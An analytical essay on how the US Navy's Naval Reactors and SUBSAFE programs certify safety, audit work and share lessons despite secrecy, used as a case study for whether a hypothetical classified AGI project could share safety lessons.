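# Sharing safety lessons from a classified program: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the case for a secret AGI project

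## The two Navy programs and the secrecy around them

Naval Reactors (NR) is responsible for every nuclear power plant in the US Navy, from design to disposal. SUBSAFE, a separate Navy program, certifies that a submarine will keep water out and can get back to the surface if some comes in. Both work on warships whose designs are secret, but both have explained to outsiders how they prevent accidents. NASA studied the two programs in an exchange that began in August 2002. More than twenty years earlier, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded NR, had described its reactor safety training to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

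In its report on the visits, NASA (2003) noted that most of NR's technical requirements are classified, but it described the thinking behind them. Several things must go wrong together before a plant becomes unsafe. The design gives operators time to respond and to back each other up. Different groups analyze the same design separately, so that one may catch what another missed. A reader with no security clearance can therefore learn a fair amount about how NR keeps a reactor safe while learning almost nothing about the reactor itself. The practice continues. NR's present director told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that his engineers share relevant knowledge with others "where feasible" (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

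If a secret program can share safety lessons without revealing how its technology works, a government that built advanced AI in secret might also be able to share lessons from its own failures. The strength of that argument depends on the details of the naval case, starting with what the two programs are and what the secrecy covers.

### Naval Reactors

The Navy founded NR on 4 August 1948 as a branch of its Bureau of Ships, with Rickover at its head. The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the program's own handbook, explains that the Navy could not build a reactor by itself because Congress had given sole responsibility for developing atomic energy to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Rickover solved this by holding a post in both organizations. The Commission's share of NR later passed to the Department of Energy and then, in 2000,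 to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. NR remained a joint Navy and civilian program through both moves.

President Reagan wrote the arrangement into Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) sets up two units, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Department of the Navy, under a single director. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, can be an officer or a civilian, and serves for eight years, which NASA called the longest chartered tenure in the military. The Secretaries of Energy and of the Navy can shorten or extend the term if both agree. Two directors in a row served their eight years, from 1996 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2012, but the next one left after three years, in 2015.

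Congress then kept the order in force through a statute in 1984 and another in 1999, the second "until changed by law", according to the US Code on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. On 18 December 2025 Congress repealed one of the older provisions and restated the rule in 10 U.S.C. 6102, which Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* reproduces. In practice, a president who wanted to change NR would need Congress to act. The director of NR is also, on paper, a deputy administrator of NNSA, but the Code excludes [the functions that the order assigns to NR](#) from the NNSA head's authority over the agency's programs.

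That exception is in the U.S. Code section on the NNSA Administrator, published on GovInfo, and it means that NR's nominal superior does not control its central work.

The order also gives the director responsibility for reactor safety, including the power to prescribe and enforce the standards, and for overseeing supporting matters, including security and public information. Most governments would keep these duties apart. Combining them probably made it easier for NR to talk about safety, since one office could weigh the benefit of speaking against the risk. It is also a reason to ask who else could check what NR said.

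The Naval Reactors headquarters is small for what it controls. In 2003 NASA counted about 380 people there, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. Two dedicated laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York, do most of the research. The government owns both laboratories and a contractor runs them. Together, the laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people.

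The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, is the best source for NR's current size. NR now supports 96 reactor plants in a fleet of 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers and three research and training platforms. Congress gave it $2.134 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the department asked for $2.394 billion for 2027. Those sums cover only the Energy Department's side of the program. By December 2024 NR had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), up from about 5,400 when NASA visited.

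### SUBSAFE and the division of submarine hazards

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE deal with different dangers. SUBSAFE, which the Navy created in 1963 after the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, does not cover the reactor. People often confuse the two programs because both concern submarines, both sit within the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, and NASA studied them one after the other.

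A chart in NASA's report makes the division plain. It sorts the hazards of a submarine into groups and names the offices responsible for each:

- Flooding, loss of depth control and the inability to recover from them belong to SUBSAFE.
- An accident in the reactor plant belongs to NR, which appears on the chart under its NAVSEA code, 08.
- Weapons hazards include accidental detonation and mishandling.
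- System failures include electric shock, battery explosions, steam leaks and bad air.

The chart also lists deep-submergence equipment, fire and toxic materials, and undetected shipyard mistakes. NASA studied SUBSAFE and NR because it thought they offered the most useful comparison with human space flight. They were only two of the Navy's submarine safety domains, as NASA acknowledged, so its study was not a full account of how the Navy keeps a submarine safe.

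The programs also differ in scope. SUBSAFE certifies submarines against a set of requirements. NR is an organization that hires and trains people, runs laboratories and supervises reactor plants, including those in aircraft carriers, until their disposal. The chart shows NR with both technical authority (the power to set requirements and to approve or refuse departures from them) and responsibility for verifying compliance. On the non-nuclear side, it shows NAVSEA's engineering directorate with technical authority and a different office verifying compliance.

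The distinction between Naval Reactors (NR) and SUBSAFE matters when somebody cites a safety record. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, wrote in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that US ships had steamed over 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed health or the environment. The Department of Energy's handbook lists two nuclear submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, as lost at sea. The two statements are compatible because the first is about harm from reactors and the second is about lost ships. The mileage record, which is the program's own account, is evidence about NR's methods but provides very little evidence about SUBSAFE's.

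### What the secrecy rules cover

Most of the secrecy on the nuclear side rests on two legal categories. One is Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The energy clause covers data on a ship's reactor. Congress left the definition in section 11 y. of the Act when it reorganized the law on NNSA in December 2025, and the new chapter, in FedLexGraph's *Organizational Matters*, refers back to that section.

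Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI) is a wider category with its own rules, set out in the U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2010). The rules cover documents, drawings, computer media, equipment and components, whether or not the information is classified. Some classified NNPI is not Restricted Data. An old Navy training text, Navy Advancement's *Personnel Security Clearances*, gives separate declassification markings for documents of this kind.

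The government leaves some NNPI unclassified but restricts who may see it, because shipbuilders and their suppliers have to handle drawings, parts and test procedures every day, and the work would be very slow if all of it were classified. HII's *Safeguarding Unclassified Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2025), a memo from the company that owns the Newport News shipyard, tells suppliers that they must protect the information to have access to it. Contract language from NAVSUP, the Navy's supply command, limits access to government and contractor parties who need the information for their work. The DoD CUI Program's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* page, in the Defense Department's registry of controlled unclassified information, requires the marking NOFORN, which forbids release to foreign nationals. The worry is presumably that a foreign navy could work out a good deal about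 the plant from several hundred pump drawings, even if one drawing may reveal little.

The kinds of information kept secret are fairly clear. They include the design of the core and its fuel, the materials and how manufacturers make them, the arrangement of the plant inside the hull, and test results. Secrecy about these also protects the qualities that make the ships useful in war, such as how quiet they are and how well the plant withstands battle shock. The government withholds the details that would let someone copy the plant or find its weaknesses, but it publishes the general type of reactor and some headline results. The Department of Energy states that the ships use pressurized-water reactors, that the fuel elements fully contain the fission products, and that the reactor plant in a Virginia-class submarine will last the ship's planned 33 years without refueling.

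The written definition of NNPI is much broader than that list. According to HII, it covers information on the "operation, administration, training, maintenance, and repair" of propulsion plants, as well as their design. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry goes further, describing the category as information related to the safety of reactors, including setting and enforcing safety standards. Read literally, these definitions cover much of what NR told NASA. The rules therefore do not separate shareable safety methods from secret reactor details, so someone at NR had to be willing to draw that line case by case.

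### Practice lessons, incident lessons and design information

A practice lesson is knowledge of how to organize, check and decide safely, which a person can state without describing the machine. One example is NR's rule about disagreement, which a hospital or an airline could also adopt. NASA reported that NR encourages engineers to air differing opinions, and that when nobody disagrees, managers must make sure the issue is still examined critically.

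Secrecy exists to withhold design information, which is knowledge of how the protected system is built or performs, such as the arrangement of fuel in a submarine's reactor core.

An incident lesson is knowledge of what went wrong in a particular event, why, and what would prevent a repeat. NR teaches one in its seminar on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. By May 2003 NR had given the seminar 143 times, and over 5,000 people had taken it since 1996. The seminar opens with a technical presentation on the failed O-ring, a seal in the solid rocket motor, and on the events that led to the accident. The group then discusses what engineers and managers should learn from it.

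The Challenger seminar gets much of its force from the physical detail of the O-ring, which NR could use because the accident investigation had been public. The managerial lesson, that managers must seek out minority opinions, can stand without that detail. The other accidents that NASA names in NR's training, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1 (a small Army reactor), also happened outside the Navy. In these cases NR was learning from organizations whose failures were already known.

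According to NASA, lessons from operating the reactors feed into NR's technical specifications, which shape the next plant design. NASA called the specifications a repository of the lessons from 5,400 reactor-years of operation. Most of NR's technical requirements are classified, so a good part of what NR has learned from its own troubles is probably in documents that outsiders cannot read. Lessons about NR's practices spread easily, but it is harder to tell how well lessons from its incidents did, and those matter most for the comparison with AI.

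In that comparison, a classified AGI project is a hypothetical program that a state runs or controls, under government secrecy rules, to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Its incidents would matter outside the project because other developers might be building similar systems with the same faults, and because the harm from a serious failure might spread beyond the project.

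## How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE grew out of the loss of USS Thresher, a secret Navy ship and the first of a new class of nuclear attack submarine. Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard, including 17 civilians. Forty years later, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office had the final say on SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described the loss and the program to a House committee. His testimony, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), gives considerable physical detail about what probably went wrong.

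### The Navy's account of the loss

Thresher had just left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard after nine months of repairs and modifications. Before that, the Navy had put the submarine through severe shock tests. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017), the Bureau of Ships then advised the yard to look for damage, including in any silver-brazed pipe joints it could reach. (Brazing joins two pipes by running a molten silver alloy into the gap between them.)

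Thresher dived in stages, stopping every 100 feet so the crew could check its systems. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) recounts that when the submarine was near test depth, the deepest it was supposed to go, the rescue ship Skylark received a broken message about "minor difficulties" and an attempt to blow. Blowing means forcing compressed air into the ballast tanks to drive out the water and lift the boat. Another unclear message included the number 900, and then the messages stopped.

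Sullivan told the committee that nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy thinks this is what happened:

1. One or more brazed joints failed, and seawater flooded the engine room.
2. The crew could not get to the equipment that would have stopped the flooding.
3. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion.
4. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but ice formed in the air piping and choked the flow. The air could not make up for the weight of water coming in.

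The evidence for the ice came from Tinosa, a sister ship under construction at Portsmouth, whose blow system also failed a test. According to a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article, Tinosa's air piping contained strainers and orifice plates that were not part of the system's design. Air cools as it expands past a restriction, so its moisture froze, and the ice crushed the strainers and blocked the flow. No rule required the Navy to dry the air, according to a U.S. Navy history page, and Thresher's crew would have had to unbolt deck tiles to reach some of the emergency equipment.

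The court of inquiry estimated that the water came in through a hole two to five inches across, and called its account probable. Some researchers now doubt that there was major flooding at all, and the long secrecy of the inquiry has made the dispute hard to settle.

Time magazine reported from the congressional hearings that workers at the yard had also installed a fifth of the hydraulic valves backwards and then approved the job. In one dockside drill, the crew took 20 minutes to find the valve to shut off a "broken" pipe.

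In May 1961, a faulty silver-brazed joint had already caused a one-inch pipe on Thresher to fail. Invention and Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* describes how Rickover responded by requiring welded joints in every nuclear system exposed to seawater. The rest of the ship kept its brazed joints. Secrecy probably didn't keep the lesson from being applied there, since the people who needed it were building and repairing the same ship. But they answered to a different office from those working on the nuclear systems, and no office was responsible for passing the lesson on.

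### How many joints were bad

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that bore full sea pressure when the submarine was submerged. During its last yard period, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning only as far as the testing would not hold up the ship. Of those tested, 14 percent, or about 20, were substandard. Sullivan arrived at "more than 400" suspect joints by applying that rate to all 3,000, which gives 420.

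A sample of 145 leaves a wide margin of error around that figure. If 20 of 145 joints are bad, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9 to 20 percent, or roughly 270 to 610 of 3,000 joints.

The interval assumes that the yard picked the 145 joints at random and that each bad joint was independent of the others, but the yard did not pick them at random. The U.S. Naval Institute's later article says that the 145 were joints the yard had not otherwise worked on, and the Bureau had asked only for accessible joints. Joints in cramped corners were presumably harder to braze well, so the untested ones may have been worse. But the yard also tested every joint it had disconnected for repairs, and if it fixed the bad ones, some of the 3,000 were in better shape than the sample suggests. Bad joints could also have come in batches from the same worker,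 in which case the interval should be wider.

Substandard joints would not necessarily fail soon. Thresher had been to test depth more than 40 times before the shock tests. But the builders' older checks, visual inspection and pressure testing, had offered little protection. Six joints on submarines had recently failed after passing pressure tests.

The problem also went beyond one ship. *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* is a booklet of recollections that Bob Schultz and Janey Nodeen, two former submarine program officials, gathered for the fiftieth anniversary of the loss. In it, a submariner recalls that Electric Boat, the Connecticut shipbuilder, X-rayed every brazed joint on the submarine Lincoln, and that it was sobering to see so many fail.

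The difference between 270 and 610 hardly matters for the decision the Navy faced in 1963. The yard had found that about one joint in seven was substandard, and the ship sailed for a deep dive anyway. SUBSAFE's main innovation was to make a submarine's permission to dive depend on results like that one.

### Purpose, boundary and evidence

The Navy created the program in June 1963, less than two months after the loss, and issued the certification criterion on 20 December. It changed the criterion 37 times over the next 11 years and in 1974 turned it into the manual that still governs the program.

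SUBSAFE deliberately covers only flooding and recovery from it, for which it aims to provide "maximum reasonable assurance." Others are responsible for whether the submarine can carry out its mission. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a system safety textbook with a chapter on SUBSAFE, Leveson (2011) argues that this narrow scope makes the program tolerable in practice, because the extra rigor applies only where it protects the crew from flooding.

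The certification boundary covers the pressure hull and its supporting structure, the systems that contain or touch seawater, and the systems the crew would need to recover from flooding. The Navy defines the boundary in books for each class of submarine, so a worker can look up whether a given valve is inside it. Sullivan said the Navy had redrawn the boundary as submarines became better at recovering and as control over materials improved.

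Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies four things:

- **Design:** the drawings and specifications meet the SUBSAFE requirements.
- **Material:** the right metal and parts go into the submarine. NAVSEA says that its records can go back to where a metal came out of the ground and how it was smelted.
- **Fabrication:** workers use an approved procedure. For high-strength welding, the Navy approves the procedure and separately qualifies each welder who uses it.
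- **Testing:** tests start with single components and go on through whole systems to sea trials.

The proof in all four areas is objective quality evidence. The interim report on the exchange with the Navy, NASA (2002), defines this as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. Examples include weld records, test forms and approved departures from the requirements. Sullivan told the committee that the Navy cannot certify work without this evidence, however skilled the worker or good the result.

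The rule addresses a problem from the Thresher inquiry, where investigators struggled to establish whether the yard had properly pressure-tested one of the seawater systems because the paperwork was so poor. The rule also excludes some kinds of argument. Leveson notes that SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of individual failures, because people usually cannot verify the result. The rule's weakness is that it relies on trusting the people who sign the records, as falsified steel tests later showed.

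The Navy has also extended the method to software. The Virginia class was the first to rely mainly on computers for steering and diving, and the engineers who had to certify that system wrote a separate manual modeled on SUBSAFE, with its own boundary book. NASA reported that the Navy had drawn up ten rules for control of critical functions. The overriding rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

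### One repaired joint

Suppose a submarine comes into Portsmouth for an overhaul of more than six months, and the work includes remaking one joint in a seawater pipe. Under the yard's procedures, which NASA's team studied in October 2002, the joint would go through roughly these steps.

Before the submarine arrives, planners must write, review and authorize all the task instructions for the first 60 days. The boundary book shows that the pipe is inside the SUBSAFE boundary, so the job comes under re-entry control. This procedure covers any work that might change something the Navy has already certified. The yard opens a re-entry record that names the work and the standard it must meet.

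The Navy uses similar forms for pressure chambers on land, and *UFC 4-390-01* (2003), a military construction standard, sets strict rules for their use. Each form covers one system only and takes its serial number from a log. If the job changes, the technician writes a new form with the same number and a revision letter, and attaches it to the front of the old one.

The new pipe fitting then goes through receipt inspection, which can include analyzing the metal. Before installing it, workers can check its markings against a database to confirm it is SUBSAFE certified. A qualified welder makes the joint and signs for it. Inspectors examine the weld, test the pipe under pressure, and sign as well.

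If the joint falls short, the yard can redo it or seek approval to keep it as it is. The yard can approve small departures itself, within limits NAVSEA has set in writing, but must apply to the technical authority for anything beyond them. NAVSEA's *Change Synopsis*, a summary of revisions to the fleet's maintenance manual, says that before the submarine gets underway, somebody must rule on every departure submitted for evaluation.

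Closing the re-entry record requires another round of checks. Someone independent of the work reviews the paperwork for completeness. The yard must also show that it authorized the job, that workers followed the instructions, and that the test records are accurate. The yard's quality assurance office is the last to sign.

The joint is now one of thousands of items. Before the yard floods the dry dock, every shop must certify that its work for that step is complete, or get a waiver. The yard runs its own audits and must close 95 percent of its re-entry records before it can ask NAVSEA's safety office for an audit. That audit spot-checks work across the whole submarine and follows at least three critical components in depth.

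The audit may not sample this joint, so its safety depends mostly on the people who made, tested and signed for it. The audit checks whether the yard's signatures can be trusted.

Before the crew can rehearse operations at the pier, seven parties must then agree, including the ship, the shipyard, the program manager and the safety office. Sea trials follow. If they go well and the shipyard has closed the remaining items, the submarine gets permission for unrestricted operations. The Navy keeps the joint's records for the life of the submarine.

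Certification can also lapse. Inspectors must re-examine critical items at fixed intervals, and if they miss an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge until they complete it or NAVSEA grants a waiver. Leveson traces these periodic inspections to 1969, when the Navy wanted to keep the submarine Queenfish at sea for an extra year between overhauls.

Someone could apply all of this to a chemical plant without learning the pipe's diameter, alloy or the depth it has to withstand. Almost all of SUBSAFE is what the previous section called a practice lesson.

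### Three offices that can stop a certification

At headquarters, the Navy splits responsibility three ways. The program manager runs the construction or overhaul and is responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority controls the requirements and decides whether a departure from them is acceptable. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance.

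The split prevents the program manager, who is under the most pressure to finish, from relaxing a requirement. Leveson describes the manager as choosing from options the technical authority has already approved. When the submarine is ready, the manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Sullivan said each participant can stop the process until they have resolved an issue.

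In *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, Robert Frick, who certified the new submarine Seawolf, describes how this worked under pressure. The Secretary of the Navy had threatened to fire him and others if the commissioning slipped. At the certification meeting, nearly everyone said the ship was ready. Frick then asked the safety office's representative, who ignored the others' stares and said "No." This is one participant's memory, and he does not record what the objection was, but it shows the safety office using its veto when a delay could have gotten officials fired.

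The three offices are only partly independent. In 2002 the safety office and the managers of submarines already in service reported to the same admiral, the head of NAVSEA's submarine directorate, who also certified submarines after a long overhaul. NASA judged that the safety office still kept its independence, and thought it relatively immune to budget pressure because the Navy could not field a submarine without certification. But all the checks were done within the Navy, and nearly all within one command.

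### Audits and trouble reports

The Navy runs two kinds of audit. A certification audit checks whether the evidence for one submarine supports letting it dive. A functional audit checks whether an organization, such as a shipyard, an engineering office or NAVSEA headquarters itself, has procedures that can be trusted to produce work that meets the requirements. Functional audits matter most for repair periods shorter than six months, when the yard and the fleet check the work themselves and the safety office does not audit the submarine.

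A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people. According to Leveson, about 80 percent come from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters. The auditors see how another yard solves a problem they also have, and they bring the solution back to their own facilities.

Problems are reported through a separate process. NASA found that Portsmouth held about 140 formal critiques of problems in its non-nuclear work each year, usually within a day or two of the event. The yard could not use the results to discipline a worker for an honest mistake, but it could discipline someone for failing to report one. If a problem might affect another yard, Portsmouth had 24 hours to send out a preliminary report and ten days to send a final one with the root cause.

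This system shares incident lessons quickly, but only among organizations that already work on the Navy's ships. Its reports can name the part that failed because everyone who receives them is allowed to know about it.

### What the loss record proves

The Navy usually cites its record of submarine losses as evidence that SUBSAFE works. Sullivan counts 16 submarines lost to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then the Navy has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA repeated these figures in 2023. In 2026 the National Security Journal, a small defense outlet, wrote that no US submarine had been lost to flooding or structural failure in the 63 years since Thresher sank.

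The comparison with earlier losses is weaker than it looks. Leveson's chart names 15 lost submarines, one fewer than the Navy's total, and 12 of them were diesel boats that sank before 1945, several dating from around the First World War. In the roughly 18 years from 1945 until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost three submarines. Cochino sank in 1949 after a battery explosion and fire, and Stickleback sank in 1958 after a collision. Only the third loss, Thresher, was clearly the kind of accident that SUBSAFE exists to prevent.

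The modern record is three losses in 18 years and then one in the next 63, which is too few to show much by themselves. If the underlying rate had never changed, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4 percent of the time. Even that figure makes the evidence for the program look stronger than it is, because the comparison is split at 1963 due to Thresher sinking that year. Without Thresher, the figure is about 13 percent.

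The Navy also went from buying about five submarines a year before the early 1990s to about one every two years, and fewer boats at sea means fewer chances to lose one. Maintenance delays reduce time at sea too, but only slightly. Peck (2026), in *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*, reported on a government audit covering ten years. The lost days equal about 41 submarine-years, or some 6 percent of the decade for a fleet of 66.

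The effects of changes to the ships themselves are harder to separate from those of the program. After Thresher, the Navy required welded joints in seawater systems and installed a more direct emergency blow system and valves that the crew could close remotely. It also let crews use the steam left after a reactor shutdown to drive toward the surface, which the rules had not allowed on Thresher. SUBSAFE brought in many of the hardware changes, so it deserves some credit for them. But better pipes and valves would have saved lives even with mediocre paperwork, and there was no fleet with the better hardware but without the program's paperwork to compare against.

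Leveson writes that the submarine Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy shortened it and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections because of Cold War pressure. Scorpion went to sea without the new emergency blow system. SUBSAFE had itself added to delays, because its standards made some critical parts, including seawater piping, scarce.

Sullivan told Congress that the evidence on Scorpion's loss pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, and Leveson thinks the most likely cause was an explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes. NAVSEA wrote in 2023 that Scorpion sank "for unknown reasons." If the reasons are unknown, nobody can be confident that SUBSAFE would have made no difference. No certified submarine has been lost, but that record leaves out the submarines that the program did not certify in time.

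Individual accidents are better evidence. In January 2005 USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, which was close to a direct test of what SUBSAFE is meant to ensure. One crew member died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency blow worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

Dolphin, a research submarine, came much closer to disaster in May 2002. It flooded on the surface in rough seas, and all 43 people aboard had to abandon ship. Sullivan, who contributed the story to *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, estimated that the submarine was about two minutes from losing buoyancy. Over 35 years the Navy had let modifications weaken Dolphin's safety features, and two organizations had shared responsibility for the boat. The Navy responded by extending the SUBSAFE boundary to include the features that kept water out.

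The Dolphin investigators wanted to model their work on the 1963 review of the design of Thresher, the submarine whose loss led to SUBSAFE. The review was "not generally available," even inside the program, so they had to track down a copy and recirculate it among the Navy's submarine engineers.

### Complacency in the 1980s

By the mid-1980s SUBSAFE had problems, even though it had gone twenty years without losing a certified submarine. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the entire program, and in September 1985 it made the safety office an independent organization within its submarine directorate. The new office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed in service. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior submarine specialists to review how well shipyards and other facilities were applying the rules. The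 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added to the urgency.

Sullivan bluntly told Congress that the reviewers had found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success." People had begun to treat standards as goals and had become lax about tracking how each submarine was actually configured.

The Navy lost no certified submarines during this decline, so an outsider who judged SUBSAFE in 1984 by its losses would have called it a success. The Navy discovered the decline because it looked for problems, and outsiders know about it largely because the Navy chose to disclose it.

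Before 1986, according to Leveson, auditors examined individual submarines but not the organizations. People had also started to assume that after one audit, a second would find nothing. After the reforms, the Navy audited every level of the program every two years, including headquarters, where staff from the yards and other field activities could audit the people who normally audited them. The Navy also began revising the SUBSAFE manual in 1986, and concluded that the office checking compliance needed the same standing as the program managers and the technical authority.

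Training works against the same drift. Everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work, from apprentices to admirals, attends a session each year. They watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The session also covers deficiencies found in recent audits.

By the time of Sullivan's testimony, the threat was a shortage of people. NAVSEA had been losing about 750 engineers a year in the late 1990s. It had since hired 1,000, but the net gain was only 300. Sullivan told the committee he was still worried about whether NAVSEA could properly oversee submarine construction and maintenance in the near future.

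## How Naval Reactors builds safety into every engineering decision

At Naval Reactors (NR), the engineers who design a reactor plant and approve changes to it are responsible for its safety, and NR relies on many other people to check their work. NASA concluded in 2003 that NR had made safety so much a part of everyone's work that it did not need a separate safety office. NR has a safety section, but nobody in it has a veto like the one the safety office's representative used at the certification meeting for Seawolf.

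### A safety section without a veto

Naval Reactors has a section for reactor safety and analysis. In 2003 its head was one of 25 people at headquarters who reported directly to the director. The section studies unlikely but severe failures, such as a reactor producing too much power or getting too little cooling, and how they could affect the public.

NR also tracks safety problems at civilian power stations. Its contractors receive bulletins from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. If the NRC finds a fault in a pump or circuit breaker that a naval plant also uses, NR corrects the problem or replaces the part.

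The head of the safety section does not manage any part of the plant, and so faces less pressure to relax a requirement to save money. But the section cannot overrule other sections. A safety dispute, like any other technical dispute, goes to the director if lower managers cannot settle it. The safety committees at the two laboratories work similarly. They can comment on a proposal but cannot approve or reject it. If the engineers turn down a comment, the laboratory's general manager decides.

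Naval Reactors has no single document that sets out its safety criteria for reactor design. The criteria are part of the technical requirements, so an engineer who looks up the rules for a valve should find the safety rules among them.

### One change to a valve

If engineers at the Bettis laboratory want to change the metal in a coolant valve, then under the procedure NASA described, they write a recommendation without first finding out what headquarters would accept, because NR wants the laboratory's own technical judgment. The laboratory's experts in all the related disciplines review it. If one disagrees, the recommendation must include the objection and explain why the laboratory did not adopt it. An objection about reactor safety must also go to the general manager.

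The recommendation goes to the headquarters engineer responsible for that kind of valve, whom NR calls the cognizant engineer. Cognizant engineers are the lowest of four levels at headquarters, below group heads, section heads and the director. The cognizant engineer asks other sections for comments, consults more experienced colleagues, decides whether to approve the change, and writes a reply to the laboratory.

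The engineer then "tissues" the letter, which means circulating copies around headquarters for review before sending it. NR expects this version to be the engineer's best effort. The engineer makes one list of people who must agree to the letter and another of people who only receive a copy. For the valve, the first list might include the materials section, the fluid systems section and the project officer for the ship.

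Because this is left to the author, the safety section might not be on either list if the engineer does not realize that the new metal affects reactor safety. NR has two safeguards against this. Anyone who receives a copy can ask for more people to review the letter, and project officers have a particular duty to do so. The director also gets a pink copy as soon as the engineer circulates the letter. If he questions it, nobody can send it until he is satisfied, and he can bring in other disciplines himself.

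Concurrence is NR's rule that engineers from each affected discipline must agree to an action in writing or record a dissent. Each engineer must consider whether the action is acceptable in their own discipline and whether it is a good idea overall. For example, a materials engineer who likes the new metal proposed for a valve but thinks the valve will be too hard to maintain should not sign.

The engineers first try to settle disagreements among themselves, then with their section heads. If they still cannot agree, those who object write a dissent. The director discusses the letter and the dissent with them, then either asks for more analysis or makes the decision.

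If the letter changes substantially, the author must go back to everyone who has already signed, or circulate it again with a new pink copy. When a change would greatly affect how crews operate the plant, a section that includes current fleet operators reviews it, and a crew may try it under controlled conditions. Even after headquarters replies, NR expects the laboratory to speak up if it sees a technical problem with the answer.

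All of this happens in writing. Nobody can take an action by email, and a telephone call counts only if someone documents it. Urgent equipment problems have a faster route, but it still requires a written record and all the necessary reviews. Rickover thought writing improved the arguments: "Weaknesses overlooked in oral discussion become painfully obvious on the written page."

Written records also help people who were not there when a decision was made. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover said how useful it had been to go back years later and find the basis for a decision. NR encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents for the same purpose.

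A dissent ensures that the director hears the objection before he decides, but it does not block the change, so its value depends on how he treats people who disagree. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director when NASA visited, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Headquarters staff, including naval officers, wear civilian clothes, which probably makes it easier for an ensign to argue with a captain who knows less about metals.

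### Reporting small mistakes

Concurrence is meant to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. To learn from the ones that get through, NR requires ships and facilities to report deviations from normal operating conditions, including any unexpected performance by equipment or people. Even an administrative or training problem can lead to a report. By 1991 there were about 12,000 reports from NR's nine land-based prototype reactors. Congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of them and found that most were about minor problems such as blown fuses and loose wires.

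Each report describes the event and what the ship or facility will do to prevent a repeat. Engineers at headquarters review it, the director gets a copy, and NR shares it with other organizations in the program.

NR pictures its problems as a pyramid, with many minor ones at the bottom and a few serious ones near the top:

- Deficiencies form the base. In NR's latest annual report on radiation exposure, Mueller, Caskey and Tyson (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*, explain that this includes anything involving radiation that someone could have done better.
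- Near misses are in the middle. They typically get a formal management review, and headquarters gets involved in some of them.
- Incidents are above them. The ship's commanding officer or the head of the facility must write to the director about each one.

A reactor accident is at the top of the pyramid. The theory is that an organization that deals with small problems will have fewer large ones. In training, future commanding officers hear one instructor talk about megacuries of radioactivity and then another talk about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. This teaches them that crews who worry about picocuries can avoid problems with megacuries.

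Reporting small problems could plausibly help prevent large accidents if both have the same causes, such as carelessness about procedures. But this is hard to test at Naval Reactors, which says it has never had a reactor accident, so nobody can check whether years with more deficiencies had more accidents. A serious design flaw might also cause a large accident without causing small problems first, so reporting cannot replace careful review of the design.

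When something goes wrong, the people involved quickly hold a critique, as Portsmouth does for its non-nuclear work. They try to establish what happened and how, and agree on any short-term fixes, without assigning blame. The most significant events usually lead to a second meeting, with senior managers, to work out root causes and choose long-term fixes. Holding this meeting separately probably makes people less likely to settle on an explanation before they have the facts.

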